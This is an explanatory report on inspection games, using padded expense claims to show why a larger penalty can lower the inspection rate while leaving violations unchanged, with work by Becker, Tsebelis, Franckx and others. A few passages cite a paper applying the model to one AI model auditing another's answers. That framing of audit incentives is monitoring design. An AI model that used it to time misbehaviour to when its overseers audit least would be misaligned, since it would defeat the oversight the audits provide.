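# How to set inspections and penalties when most cases are correct

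## The inspection problem and its basic quantities

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two parties. One has to follow a rule but could gain by breaking it. The other can check, at some cost, whether the first has complied. Game theorists have built such models for arms-control treaties, tax returns, company accounts, pollution limits and train tickets. In each of these fields, somebody has to decide how often to check and how heavily to punish the violations found. Both decisions are hardest where nearly everybody complies, because most checks then turn up nothing but still cost money.

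Expense claims for work travel are a familiar case. Most are correct, but occasionally an employee adds a dinner that never took place. The employer cannot tell a padded claim from an honest one by its total, so it must decide whether to ask for the receipts and check them. Checking takes time and may offend an employee who has done nothing wrong.

Britain's Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), for example, regulates and pays the expenses of members of parliament. It checks each claim before or after payment, according to its *Do MPs follow the rules on business costs?* A parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's web page *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority* put compliance with the scheme at 99.9 per cent. Checking looks like poor value at that rate. In 2010–11, according to the National Audit Office's *The payment of MPs' expenses* (2011), IPSA cost £6.4 million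 to run and rejected claims worth £205,000, about 3 pence for every pound of running costs. In 38 per cent of claims, the amount claimed was less than the average cost of processing a claim.

These figures do not show that the checks were a waste. The £6.4 million paid for the whole organisation, and rejected claims are a poor measure of what checking achieves because they leave out every claim that an MP decided not to pad. The National Audit Office reported that expenses paid had fallen by £14.5 million a year compared with the previous scheme. The totals alone do not show how much of that fall came from different rules and how much from the prospect of a check.

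Ticket inspection raises the same difficulty, because income from fines is a bad guide to whether inspection works. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts from a 1997 newspaper report in which Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A single inspector on the whole network would collect enough fines to pay for himself, but many passengers would ride free. If inspectors checked everybody, all passengers would buy tickets and there would be no fines to collect.

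### The parties, the quantities and the payoffs

The *inspector* is whoever decides whether to check a case, and the *inspected party* is whoever decides whether to comply or commit a violation. The *principal* sets the rules and payments and bears the harm of violations. In a small firm, the employer is both inspector and principal. In a large firm, an auditor in the finance department may decide which expense claims to check while the owners bear the losses, so the auditor and the owners may differ on which claims are worth checking.

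The quantities below describe the problem. The amounts are in arbitrary units.

| Letter | Name | Meaning for expense claims | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | violation rate | share of claims that contain padding | depends on the employees |
| a | inspection rate | probability that the employer checks a given claim | depends on the employer |
| g | gain from a violation | what padding brings the employee, compared with complying, if nobody finds out | 10 |
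| F | penalty | what a violator loses on discovery, compared with padding unnoticed | 50 or 100 |
| c | inspection cost | what one check costs the employer, whatever it finds | 1 |
| b | catch reward | what the employer gains by finding a violation, before the inspection cost | 39 |
| w | cost of a needless inspection | the employer's extra loss from checking a correct claim | 1 |
| t | sensitivity | probability that the employer, on checking a padded claim, judges it a violation | 1, unless stated |
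| f | false-positive rate | probability that the employer, on checking a correct claim, judges it a violation | 0, unless stated |

The penalty F includes the loss of the gain itself, so an employee who has to hand back the 10 and also pay a fine of 40 has lost 50 compared with getting away with it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) uses "fine" only for the part that comes on top of the lost profit, so F in the table equals that fine plus the lost profit.

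The catch reward b covers everything that makes finding a violation better for the inspector than overlooking it, such as recovered money, further losses avoided or credit with a superior. In the example, b stays at 39 whether the penalty is 50 or 100. This fits penalties that bring the employer no income, such as a formal warning or a dismissal. But on the Munich trains, the transport association keeps the fine, so a higher fine also raises its catch reward.

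w counts only what the inspector loses. The National Audit Office estimated that MPs and their staff spent £2.4 million worth of time dealing with expenses. Such a cost enters w only to the extent that it affects the inspector, for example through complaints or work left undone.

The table uses these values and assumes a penalty of 50 and checks that make no mistakes. Each cell shows the employee's payoff first and the employer's second for one combination of choices.

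| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee complies** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Employee violates** | −40, 38 | 10, 0 |

Checking a correct claim costs the employer c + w = 2. Checking a padded claim gains the employer b − c = 38 and leaves the employee with g − F = −40. Raising the penalty F to 100 lowers the employee's payoff from −40 to −90 and changes nothing else in the table.

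The employer's payoffs measure the difference that a check makes, so b already includes the harm of a missed violation where the inspector bears it. The employer's payoff in the bottom right cell is therefore zero, even though an unnoticed violation can still do harm. Kolokoltsov and colleagues instead give the harm its own payoff. In their simplest game, the inspector gets 1 for catching a violator, −2 for missing one, and −1 for inspecting someone who complied. Checking a violator is then worth 3 more than not checking, which corresponds to c = 1, b = 4 and w = 0.

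### When a violation does not pay

Suppose the employee knows the inspection rate. Padding brings 10 if nobody checks and 10 − F if somebody does, so its expected payoff is

(1 − a) × g + a × (g − F) = g − a × F.

Complying brings 0, so the employee has no incentive to violate when a × F is at least g. When the two are equal, he is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he complies.

The condition comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Someone who cares only about the average outcome therefore compares the gain with the probability of conviction times the punishment. That probability covers every step from offence to conviction, so if checks find only a share t of the violations they examine, a × t replaces a.

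With F = 50, an inspection rate of 0.2 is just enough, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. With F = 100, a rate of 0.1 is just enough, so the employer checks 100 of every thousand claims instead of 200. If all claims are correct, as the condition implies, each check costs the employer 2, and the total cost falls from 400 to 200 with no loss of deterrence. Becker extended this reasoning to conclude that if offenders respond only to the product of probability and punishment, and only catching them costs money, society does best with a probability close to zero and a punishment high enough to compensate.

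Becker did not think that real offenders behave this way. Someone who dislikes risk finds a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 worse than a 20 per cent chance of losing 50, while someone who enjoys risk finds it less bad. Becker inferred that offenders tend to like risk. He cited the common view among judges that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, and estimates for seven felonies across American states that usually agreed. The estimates were statistical relations between states, and a taste for risk is only one possible explanation for them. If the pattern holds for expense claims, though, halving the inspection rate while doubling the penalty would weaken deterrence. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

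### Best responses and mixed equilibrium

Becker's condition takes the inspection rate as given. In the expenses problem somebody has to choose it, and that person has interests too.

A *best response* is the choice that serves one party best, given what the other is doing. No pair of fixed choices in the payoff table is stable, because one party can always do better by switching. If the employer never checks, the employee's best response is to pad. If the employee always pads, the employer's best response is to check every claim, and the employee then does better to comply. But when every claim is correct, each check loses the employer 2, so the employer does better to stop checking, and the employee's best response is to pad again.

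The outcome can be stable if employees pad claims and the employer checks them with certain probabilities. Suppose 1 claim in 100 contains padding. A check then brings the employer 0.01 × 38 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.6 on average, so the best response is not to check. If 1 claim in 10 contains padding, a check brings 0.1 × 38 − 0.9 × 2 = 2 on average, so the best response is to check everything. The *break-even violation rate*, at which one more inspection neither gains nor loses the employer anything, is between these two rates. With F = 50, employees prefer to pad when the inspection rate is below 0.2 and to comply when it is above 0.2.

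A *mixed equilibrium* is a pair of probabilities, one for violating and one for inspecting, where neither side gains by changing only its own. It is a type of Nash equilibrium. The employer's break-even rate does not depend on the penalty F, so a larger penalty can reduce inspections instead of violations.

Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, explains that people's actions only need to look random to the other side, so employees need not roll dice over their expense claims. A violation rate of 5 per cent can describe a workforce in which 5 employees in 100 always pad their claims and 95 never do. He takes more seriously the objection that each party in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between its options, so nothing in its own payoffs holds it to the exact probability that keeps the other side indifferent. If the violation rate drifts a little above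 break-even, the employer's best response jumps from occasional checks to checking everything. Reading the probabilities as shares of a population makes them easier to picture but, as Rasmusen concedes, does not explain why one indifferent person complies and another does not.

Inspecting at random because one is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting also differs from announcing a random sample in advance. In Rasmusen's tax example, an authority that has announced a sample must carry out the costly audits even when every taxpayer obeys. *Commitment* is the ability to announce an inspection rate and keep to it even when inspecting is no longer worthwhile. An employer who announces a rate of 0.2 and is believed will face only correct claims and lose 2 on every check. The employer will therefore be tempted to skip this month's checks, and if the employees expect that, the announcement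 will not deter them.

### Needless inspections, false positives and missed violations

Inspection can go wrong in three ways that people often lump together. A *needless inspection* is a check on a correct case. It wastes effort and may cause resentment, but the inspector can still reach the right verdict. In a *false positive*, the inspector checks a correct case and wrongly judges it a violation, accusing an honest employee. A *missed violation* goes unpunished, either because nobody checked the case or because the inspector checked it and found nothing wrong.

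Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims contain padding, and the employer checks a fifth of each kind, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The employer makes 180 needless inspections of correct claims, clearing the employee in 171 and producing false positives in the other 9. Of the 20 padded claims checked, the employer detects 18 and misses 2. The other 80 padded claims are never checked, so there are 82 missed violations in total. Better-trained inspectors could have prevented only 2 of these. Catching the other 80 would have required more checks.

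The inspection literature's terms for these errors come from statistics. Kolokoltsov and colleagues define an error of the first kind as a false alarm when the inspected party has acted legally, and an error of the second kind as a failure to raise the alarm when the party has acted illegally. Their probability of a false alarm corresponds to f, and their probability of non-detection to 1 − t. Neither term covers violations in cases that nobody inspected, which are easy to overlook when reading official figures. A compliance rate based on the results of checks counts every missed violation as compliance.

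### Origins

The study of inspection as a game began with the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the inspected side in this model as able to count the inspector's visits and choose when to violate. He credits Michael Maschler, writing in 1966, with the idea of an inspector who commits to a schedule in advance. Becker, in his 1968 article on crime, asked instead which combination of enforcement and punishment minimises the total loss to society, including both the harm of offences and the cost of preventing them. By the time of *Inspection games*,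 a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, the arms-control models had spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Becker's society chooses a probability of conviction as a matter of policy, whereas the inspector in a game acts on his own interests and responds to what he expects the other side to do. An employer who decides claim by claim whether a check is worth the trouble is like that inspector, and Becker's condition alone does not determine how often he will check.

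## Why a larger penalty can reduce inspection instead of violations

Suppose the penalty for a padded expense claim doubles from 50 to 100 and nothing else changes. If the employer decides claim by claim whether a check is worthwhile, the inspection rate falls from 20 per cent to 10, and employees still pad 5 per cent of claims. On Becker's reasoning, padding should become rarer, because he takes the inspection rate as given.

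### Solving the game

With a penalty of 100, as with 50, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The table gives the payoff before and after each switch.

| Current choices | Who switches | Payoff change, F = 50 | Payoff change, F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee complies, employer inspects | Employer stops inspecting | −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 |
| Employee complies, employer does not inspect | Employee violates | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
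| Employee violates, employer does not inspect | Employer inspects | 0 to 38 | 0 to 38 |
| Employee violates, employer inspects | Employee complies | −40 to 0 | −90 to 0 |

The larger penalty affects only the last row. An employee who is sure he will be checked now has a stronger reason to comply, but he already had enough reason. The employer has as much reason as before to stop checking correct claims.

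An equilibrium therefore has to consist of probabilities, and both sides have to be indifferent between their options, since anyone who strictly preferred one would choose it every time. The employee is indifferent at the inspection rate that is just enough to deter padding,

a = g / F,

which is 20 per cent for a penalty of 50 and 10 per cent for a penalty of 100.

For the employer, a check gains b − c if the claim contains padding and loses c + w if it does not. The average result of a check is

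q × (b − c) − (1 − q) × (c + w) = q × (b + w) − (c + w),

and this is zero when

q = (c + w) / (b + w).

In the example, q = 2/40, or 5 per cent. The employer gains 38 by finding a padded claim and loses 2 by checking a correct one, so one find offsets 19 needless checks, and the employer breaks even when 1 claim in 20 is padded.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same two rates for citizens and police, without the extra cost w. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula, including w, for a setting where one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. The paper calls w the cost of a false positive, but in its basic model the auditor incurs w for auditing any correct answer, even when the audit reaches the right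 verdict.

When inspectors can miss violations, the rates change, but the only equilibrium in the general version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues is still mixed, with some violations and some inspections. If the employer recognises 90 per cent of the padded claims it checks (t = 0.9), b × t replaces b in the break-even formula and F × t replaces F in the inspection rate. The violation rate then rises to about 5.5 per cent, and the inspection rate for a penalty of 50 rises to about 22 per cent. Doubling the penalty would again halve the inspection rate and leave the violation rate unchanged.

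### Why each side's payoffs determine the other's behaviour

The employee's gain and penalty appear only in the formula for the inspection rate, and the employer's costs and reward appear only in the formula for the violation rate. The formulas are correct, though they look wrong at first because one expects people to respond to their own incentives. Each side does respond to its own incentives, but it also responds to the other side's.

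Suppose the employer went on checking 20 per cent of claims after the penalty had doubled. An employee who padded a claim would lose 10 on average (10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10), so nobody would pad. The employer would then lose 2 on every check and have no reason to continue. Inspection can settle only at a rate where some employees are still willing to pad, and with a penalty of 100 that rate is 10 per cent. The cut in checking exactly cancels the increase in the penalty, so the average penalty per padded claim, a × F, remains 10.

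A violation rate other than 5 per cent cannot last either. If employees padded less than 5 per cent of claims, the employer would stop checking and everybody would pad. If they padded more, the employer would check everything and nobody would pad. The penalty does not affect this threshold, and neither does the gain from a violation. If padding brought 20 instead of 10, with a penalty of 50, the employer would check 40 per cent of claims and employees would still pad 5 per cent.

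At 5 per cent, the employer has no reason to check more or less, so the employees' incentives do not change either. Game theorists often say that each player chooses a probability that makes the other indifferent, but employees do not care whether the employer is indifferent.

### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to criticize the economics of crime in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which compares two decisions. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can take the probability of rain from the weather forecast, because rain does not depend on how many people go out. A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the probability of meeting the police as fixed in this way. It depends on what drivers do, because the police prefer to enforce the speed limit when drivers break it and to relax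 when drivers obey.

Tsebelis called treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. He argued that Becker and later economists had committed this fallacy by assuming that offenders weigh a fixed probability of punishment, without asking how the police would react to the offenders' response.

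Tsebelis's result depends on four assumptions about preferences. Drivers prefer to speed when no police are present and to obey the limit when police are present. The police prefer to enforce the law when drivers break it and not to when drivers obey, because enforcement uses resources. In this report's notation, these assumptions are g > 0, F > g, b > c and c + w > 0. The expenses example meets all of them. Tsebelis proved that under these assumptions the only equilibrium is mixed, and that a larger penalty reduces the frequency of enforcement but leaves the frequency of violations unchanged.

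He applied the same argument to policies that reward good behaviour, such as the better welfare provision that some sociologists recommended to make crime a less attractive career. In the model, making compliance more attractive reduces inspection and leaves the violation rate unchanged, just as raising the penalty does. Suppose the employer raises the ordinary meal allowance, so that padding brings an employee only 8 more than an honest claim. With a penalty of 50, the inspection rate falls from 20 to 16 per cent, and employees pad as often as before.

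Tsebelis also considered criminals who can choose among several offences and police who can divide their time among them. He argued that if this larger game has no stable outcome in which each side always makes the same choice, changing one side's payoffs either leaves the probabilities of its options unchanged or changes which options it uses. In the second case, penalties still have some influence. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) analysed people or firms that can choose among several levels of spending on compliance, such as pollution control. In its mixed equilibria, the fines determine which levels of spending occur, but small changes in the fines do not alter how often each occurs. A large enough change could therefore replace serious violations with milder ones.

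*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) concludes that reducing crime in equilibrium requires changing the payoffs of the police. *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* (Tsebelis, 1991) criticises formal models in which higher fines make firms comply more. Those models take the probability of being caught as given, whereas Tsebelis wanted to derive it from a regulator pursuing its own gains.

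Critics disputed several of his assumptions. According to Franckx, one of these was that the police cannot announce a policy and stick to it. Chiarini and Marzano (2016) objected in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* that a larger penalty can also raise the inspector's payoff.

Tsebelis offered weak empirical support for his model. Some studies had found less crime where penalties were larger and others had found more, and a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence could not confirm a deterrent effect. Tsebelis took this lack of clear evidence as indirect support, but it is just as compatible with a deterrent effect that is hard to measure. He also suggested that legislators may respond to rising crime with stricter penalties, which could produce a positive correlation between penalties and crime even if penalties deter.

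### What happens after the penalty rises

Tsebelis thought it plausible that a larger penalty would reduce violations in the short run, that the police would notice and enforce the law less, and that violations would then return.

The table shows such a sequence for the expenses example. The inspection and violation rates in the middle rows are made up to illustrate the direction of each step, and the payoffs are calculated from them.

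| Stage | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Padding brings the employee | A check brings the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, F = 50 | 20% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty rises to 100 | 20% | 5% | −10 | 0 |
| Violations dip | 20% | 2% | −10 | −1.2 |
| Checks fall | 5% | 2% | 5 | −1.2 |
| Violations return | 5% | 8% | 5 | 1.2 |
| New equilibrium | 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The dip in padding lasts until the employer notices that checking is no longer worthwhile and does less of it. If the employer reviews its checking policy once a year, employees may pad less for most of that year. A study comparing the months before and after the change would then make the larger penalty appear to have worked.

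The step from the fifth row to the last is less certain than it looks. Tsebelis argued that even unsophisticated players would reach the equilibrium by switching to whatever had been working better for them. Ishikawa and Fontanari examined this kind of adjustment in very large populations, where an option spreads when it does better than average. In their model, the two rates circle the equilibrium indefinitely, with violations rising when inspection is low and inspection rising when violations are high. Over a complete cycle, the average violation rate equals the break-even rate and the average inspection rate equals the gain divided by the penalty. Tsebelis's conclusion therefore holds for long-run averages, but the rates at any particular time may be far from them.

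A larger penalty can make the swings worse. In one of Ishikawa and Fontanari's examples, the break-even rate was 25 per cent, and half the citizens started as offenders. With a very large penalty, inspection stayed low for much of the cycle, and at the peak nearly all citizens committed crimes.

Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated a small population of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. In a population this small, chance eventually ends the cycles by eliminating one of the options, usually crime when penalties are very large. They see this as a solution to the paradox. But people in their simulation can only copy others, so nobody can start offending again once the last offender stops, whereas a real employee can think of padding a claim without seeing a colleague do it. Even in their model, the penalty has no effect when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens.

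### What does change the violation rate

The violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs, so changing them can reduce it. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time from the standard example, in which the penalty is 50.

| Change | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| Penalty F rises from 50 to 100 | 5% | 10% |
| Gain g rises from 10 to 20 | 5% | 40% |
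| Catch reward b rises from 39 to 79 | 2.5% | 20% |
| Cost of a needless inspection w falls from 1 to 0 | about 2.6% | 20% |
| Inspection cost c falls from 1 to 0.5 | 3.75% | 20% |

With a catch reward of 79, finding a padded claim gains the employer 78, which offsets the loss from 39 needless checks, so the employer is willing to check even if only 1 claim in 40 is padded. Removing the extra loss from a needless inspection works almost as well. The employer then loses only 1 for each correct claim checked, so a gain of 38 from finding a padded claim offsets 38 needless checks. An employer might do this by making checks less offensive to honest employees, without paying anybody more for finding violations.

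In equilibrium, an employer with a larger catch reward inspects as often as before. When the reward first rises to 79, employees are still padding 5 per cent of claims, and each check gains the employer 2. The employer checks more, padding stops being worthwhile and the violation rate falls. Once it reaches 2.5 per cent, the extra checks no longer bring a net gain, and inspection can return to 20 per cent. Someone who compared only the starting and final inspection rates might miss that the new reward had halved violations.

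No finite reward brings the violation rate to zero as long as checking correct claims is costly. Agarwal and colleagues list the conditions under which full compliance would be stable. If the inspector never checks, a violation must bring no gain. If the inspector checks everything, checking a correct case must have no net cost to the inspector, or must bring a net benefit.

### Why a mostly correct population discourages inspection

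In the example, the average result of a check is 40q − 2. The employer therefore loses on the average check when fewer than 5 per cent of claims are padded, and loses more as employees become more honest. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 checks would find 10 padded claims, for a gain of 380, and 990 correct ones, for a loss of 1,980. The employer would lose 1,600 overall, or 1.6 per check. Checking fewer claims would reduce the total loss, but the average loss per check would stay the same if the claims were chosen at random.

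Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about their AI auditor. Stronger penalties can make the model that answers questions behave better, but the auditor is then checking mostly good behavior, so its audits mainly produce costs and mistaken accusations.

The reward needed to motivate an inspector rises steeply as violations become rarer. If 99.9 per cent of claims are correct, as official figures suggest for British members of parliament, an inspector with c = 1 and w = 1 needs a reward of 1,999 for each violation caught to break even, about 50 times the reward in the example.

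Many employees would also comply without any threat of inspection. Suppose 97 in 100 would never pad a claim, the other three always pad, and each employee submits the same number of claims. The violation rate is then 3 per cent and a check loses 0.8 on average, so the employer never checks and the three go on padding. Doubling the penalty changes neither the violation rate nor the inspection rate, which is already zero. Raising the catch reward to 79 would help by lowering the break-even rate to 2.5 per cent, which would make some checks worthwhile.

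### What a larger penalty still achieves

Even if a larger penalty does not reduce violations in equilibrium, it can reduce the cost of inspection. These are the example's numbers for every 1,000 claims.

| | F = 50 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Padded claims | 50 | 50 |
| Claims checked | 200 | 100 |
| Correct claims checked | 190 | 95 |
| Padded claims found | 10 | 5 |
| Padded claims missed | 40 | 45 |
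| Spending on checks, at 1 each | 200 | 100 |

Half as many honest employees have to produce their receipts, and the employer spends half as much on checks. But it also finds half as many padded claims, and the rewards it loses cancel out the savings. In both columns, the rewards from catches exactly cover the employer's inspection losses.

The saving is worth more to a principal who pays for inspections but doesn't receive the catch reward. Suppose the owners of a large firm pay for the auditor's time, while much of the catch reward is the auditor's reputation for finding padded claims. Doubling the penalty saves the owners 100 in inspection costs and lets 5 more padded claims go unnoticed. Counting only these two effects, the owners gain if missing a padded claim rather than finding it costs them less than 20.

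Tsebelis argued that people at the top of an organisation, if they can design its rules, will raise both penalties for violations and rewards for good behaviour so that they can monitor less, even though subordinates will break the rules as often as before. He added that they may have to weigh this saving against the anxiety that large penalties cause.

### When the penalty is too small or a catch is worth too little

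Penalties do affect violations when they are smaller than the gain from cheating. Suppose an employee caught padding a claim by 10 has to pay back only 8 and suffers no other penalty. He still keeps 2, so he pads every claim even though he is certain to be checked. The employer gains 38 from each check and therefore inspects every claim. Raising the penalty from 8 to 12 makes a padded claim unprofitable when checked. The violation rate falls from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, and the inspection rate from 100 per cent to about 83 per cent. Raising the penalty further reduces only the inspection rate.

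Tsebelis applied this distinction to economic sanctions. He concluded that if the target country loses less from sanctions than it gains from its offending policy, it will always continue the policy and the other country will not impose sanctions. The second part of this conclusion holds only if the other country loses more than it gains by imposing sanctions, perhaps through lost trade. An inspector who gains from punishing a violation will keep doing so even if it deters nobody, as the employer does in the example.

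If a catch is worth less to the employer than a check costs, no penalty has any effect. With an inspection cost of 1 and a catch reward of 0.5, the employer loses 0.5 on each check even when every claim is padded. Franckx shows that the inspector then never inspects and the inspected party spends nothing on compliance, regardless of the fines. The break-even formula gives a violation rate of 133 per cent, which is impossible, so there is no mixed equilibrium. The penalty can matter only if the employer values catches more. With a catch reward of 3, for example, some checks become worthwhile and the violation rate falls to 50 per cent.

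## Which assumptions the result depends on

In the expenses example, doubling the penalty does not reduce padding, because in a mixed equilibrium a change in one party's payoffs alters only the other party's behaviour. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, called this rule the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition". They argued that it holds only under narrow conditions, and that much economic policy would be pointless if it held everywhere. One condition is that both sides move at once, so the rule fails when the inspector can commit to an inspection rate first. The other conditions can fail even when the inspector cannot commit.

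### An inspector who shares in the penalty

So far, catching a violation has been worth 39 to the employer, whatever the penalty. Franckx explicitly makes the same assumption by specifying that the inspection agency receives none of the fines. If the inspector keeps part of the penalty, a larger penalty makes each catch worth more and so lowers the violation rate at which inspections break even. Chiarini and Marzano's objection to Tsebelis relies on this effect.

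If the employer keeps half of a penalty of 50, the catch reward of 39 consists of 25 from the penalty and 14 from other benefits, such as avoided losses. Doubling the penalty raises the reward to 14 + 50 = 64, and the violation rate falls to 2/65, or about 3.1 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for smaller shares, with the other benefits adjusted so that the reward always starts at 39.

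| Employer's share of the penalty | Catch reward, F = 100 | Violation rate, F = 50 | Violation rate, F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 5% | 5% |
| A tenth | 44 | 5% | 4.4% |
| A quarter | 51.5 | 5% | 3.8% |
| Half | 64 | 5% | 3.1% |

In every row, the inspection rate still falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

In the general game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector receives the whole fine and avoids the loss from the violation, so the inspector gains from a catch exactly what the violator loses. Inspecting someone who has complied carries no extra cost. With perfect detection, the violation rate is the inspection cost divided by the penalty, c/F, so doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 halves the rate from 2 to 1 per cent.

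Some inspectors have a financial interest in catching violations. Dilmé and Garrett (2015), in *Residual Deterrence*, give the example of the police department in Ferguson, Missouri, which focused on raising revenue by writing tickets.

A larger penalty can also lower the manager's reward for catching a padded claim. A manager who would willingly report a colleague if the penalty were a formal warning may hesitate if the colleague would lose his job. If doubling the penalty lowers the catch reward from 39 to 19, the break-even rate rises to 2/20, and employees pad 10 per cent of claims instead of 5.

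The result also changes if an auditor who finds a padded claim can take a bribe to keep quiet. The employee will pay more for silence when the official penalty is larger, so a larger penalty raises the auditor's reward for finding violations and makes padding rarer. A campaign against bribery can therefore increase padding. If the auditor used to take 39 from each employee he caught, and honest reporting earns him only 19 in credit with his superiors, ending the bribes raises the violation rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

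### Checks that become more expensive as their number grows

Each additional check may cost more than the last, because an auditor can check the first few claims in spare moments but has to put off other work to check more. Suppose one more check costs 5a when the inspection rate is a. At a rate of 20 per cent, it costs 1, the usual inspection cost, so with a penalty of 50 the equilibrium is the same as before.

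With a penalty of 100, the inspection rate falls to 10 per cent, and one more check costs only 0.5. The break-even violation rate becomes

q = (0.5 + 1) / (39 + 1) = 3.75 per cent.

The larger penalty lets the employer drop its most expensive checks. The remaining checks cost less and are worthwhile at a lower violation rate, so padding has to become rarer before the employer stops checking. Even if the penalty grew so large that the employer hardly needed to check anything, the violation rate would stay above 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because each check of an honest claim would still cause resentment (w = 1).

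Kolokoltsov and colleagues derive a similar formula for an inspector who supervises a large population. In their model, the violation rate equals the cost of one more inspection, at the equilibrium inspection rate, divided by the value of catching a violation. Because the inspector also collects the fines, a larger fine reduces violations by both lowering that cost and raising that value.

Rasmusen saw a difficulty in mixed equilibria, which is that nothing in a party's own payoffs holds it to the exact probability required. Rising costs remove this difficulty for the employer but not for the employees, who are still indifferent between padding their claims and not. In the example, the employer's best inspection rate is now 8q − 0.2 when the violation rate q is between 2.5 and 15 per cent. It does best to check 12 per cent of claims if 4 per cent are padded and 28 per cent if 6 per cent are.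 At a violation rate of 5 per cent, it strictly prefers to check 20 per cent.

### All-or-nothing choices

Tsebelis's basic game gives each side two options. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen objected that criminals can usually choose how much crime to commit, and police how much effort to put into stopping it. In their game with finely graded choices, each side settled on a definite level, and penalties affected crime. They compared all-or-nothing choices to an offer of 50 apples or none. A shopper may refuse the offer both before and after a price cut, even though he would have bought two or three single apples at the lower price.

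They also argued that even with a few options, payoffs are irrelevant only if the changes to them are small enough. Franckx shows exactly how large a change must be to affect behaviour when violations differ in severity. Suppose a firm can spend 20 on complete safety equipment, 8 on partial equipment or nothing, and the fines are 5 for partial equipment and 30 for none. If an inspection is certain, full compliance costs the firm 20, partial compliance 13 and no compliance 30. The firm therefore chooses partial equipment, and if that violation is worth catching, the agency inspects every time. Doubling the fines raises the cost of partial compliance to 18, which is still the cheapest option, so neither side changes its behaviour. Tripling them raises it to 23. The firm would now comply fully if inspection were certain, but the agency would then have no reason to inspect. The result is a mixed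 equilibrium in which the agency inspects 80 per cent of the time and the firm sometimes installs the complete equipment.

Tsebelis (1993) replied in *Penalty and Crime* with two further models. In the first, the police and the public each had incomplete information about the other. In the second, they had more than two options. In both models, changing the penalties still affected only the police. According to Franckx, Tsebelis attributed Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's different result to their non-linear payoffs, in which gains or costs did not grow in proportion to the amount of crime or enforcement.

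A variant of the inspection game by Kolokoltsov and colleagues suggests that people do not respond gradually to the threat of inspection even when they can choose how large a violation to commit. In this variant, the inspected party can choose a violation of any size up to a maximum, and both the gain and the fine are proportional to that size. For example, suppose an employee who is caught padding his expenses repays the padding and also pays a fine of four times that amount. He does best to pad as much as possible if the inspection rate is below 20 per cent, and not at all if it is above. At exactly 20 per cent, every amount is equally good for him.

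The equilibrium in this variant determines only the average violation. If a check costs 1 and the employer recovers the padding but not the fine, the average padding must be 1 per claim, whether one employee in ten pads by 10 or everybody pads by 1. Raising the fine to nine times the padding halves the inspection rate but leaves this average unchanged. A higher fine lowers the average in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version, but only because their inspector keeps the fine.

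Graded choices alone therefore don't restore deterrence. Some cost or benefit must also change at an uneven rate, as the cost of checking does when each additional check takes an auditor away from more valuable work. Such uneven rates seem common in practice, so a penalty that has no effect on violations is a special case. But the effect can still be weak. In the example with rising costs, doubling the penalty prevented only a quarter of the violations.

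### A limit on the number of checks

In the basic game, the inspector can check as many cases as he likes. Suppose instead that the employer has only enough staff to check 15 per cent of claims. With a penalty of 50, an employee who pads a claim gains 10 and pays an average penalty of 7.5, so everybody pads. The employer gains 38 from every check and would do more if it had the staff.

Deterrence now requires a penalty of at least 10/0.15, or about 67. Raising the penalty from 50 to 60 leaves the violation rate at 100 per cent, but raising it further to 70 cuts the rate to 5 per cent.

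The drop is this abrupt because every employee gains the same amount from padding. If their gains are spread evenly between 5 and 15, those with the least to gain stop first. The table compares the two cases.

| Penalty | Inspection rate, equal gains | Violation rate, equal gains | Inspection rate, varied gains | Violation rate, varied gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 100% | 15% | 75% |
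| 60 | 15% | 100% | 15% | 60% |
| 70 | 14.3% | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| 80 | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 120 | 8.3% | 5% | 12.1% | 5% |

When people gain different amounts from violations, Becker's reasoning works well up to a penalty of about 97. In this range, the employer checks as much as it can, so the inspection rate does not fall and every increase in the penalty deters more people. At higher penalties, violations are rare enough for the employer to inspect less, and Tsebelis's result applies.

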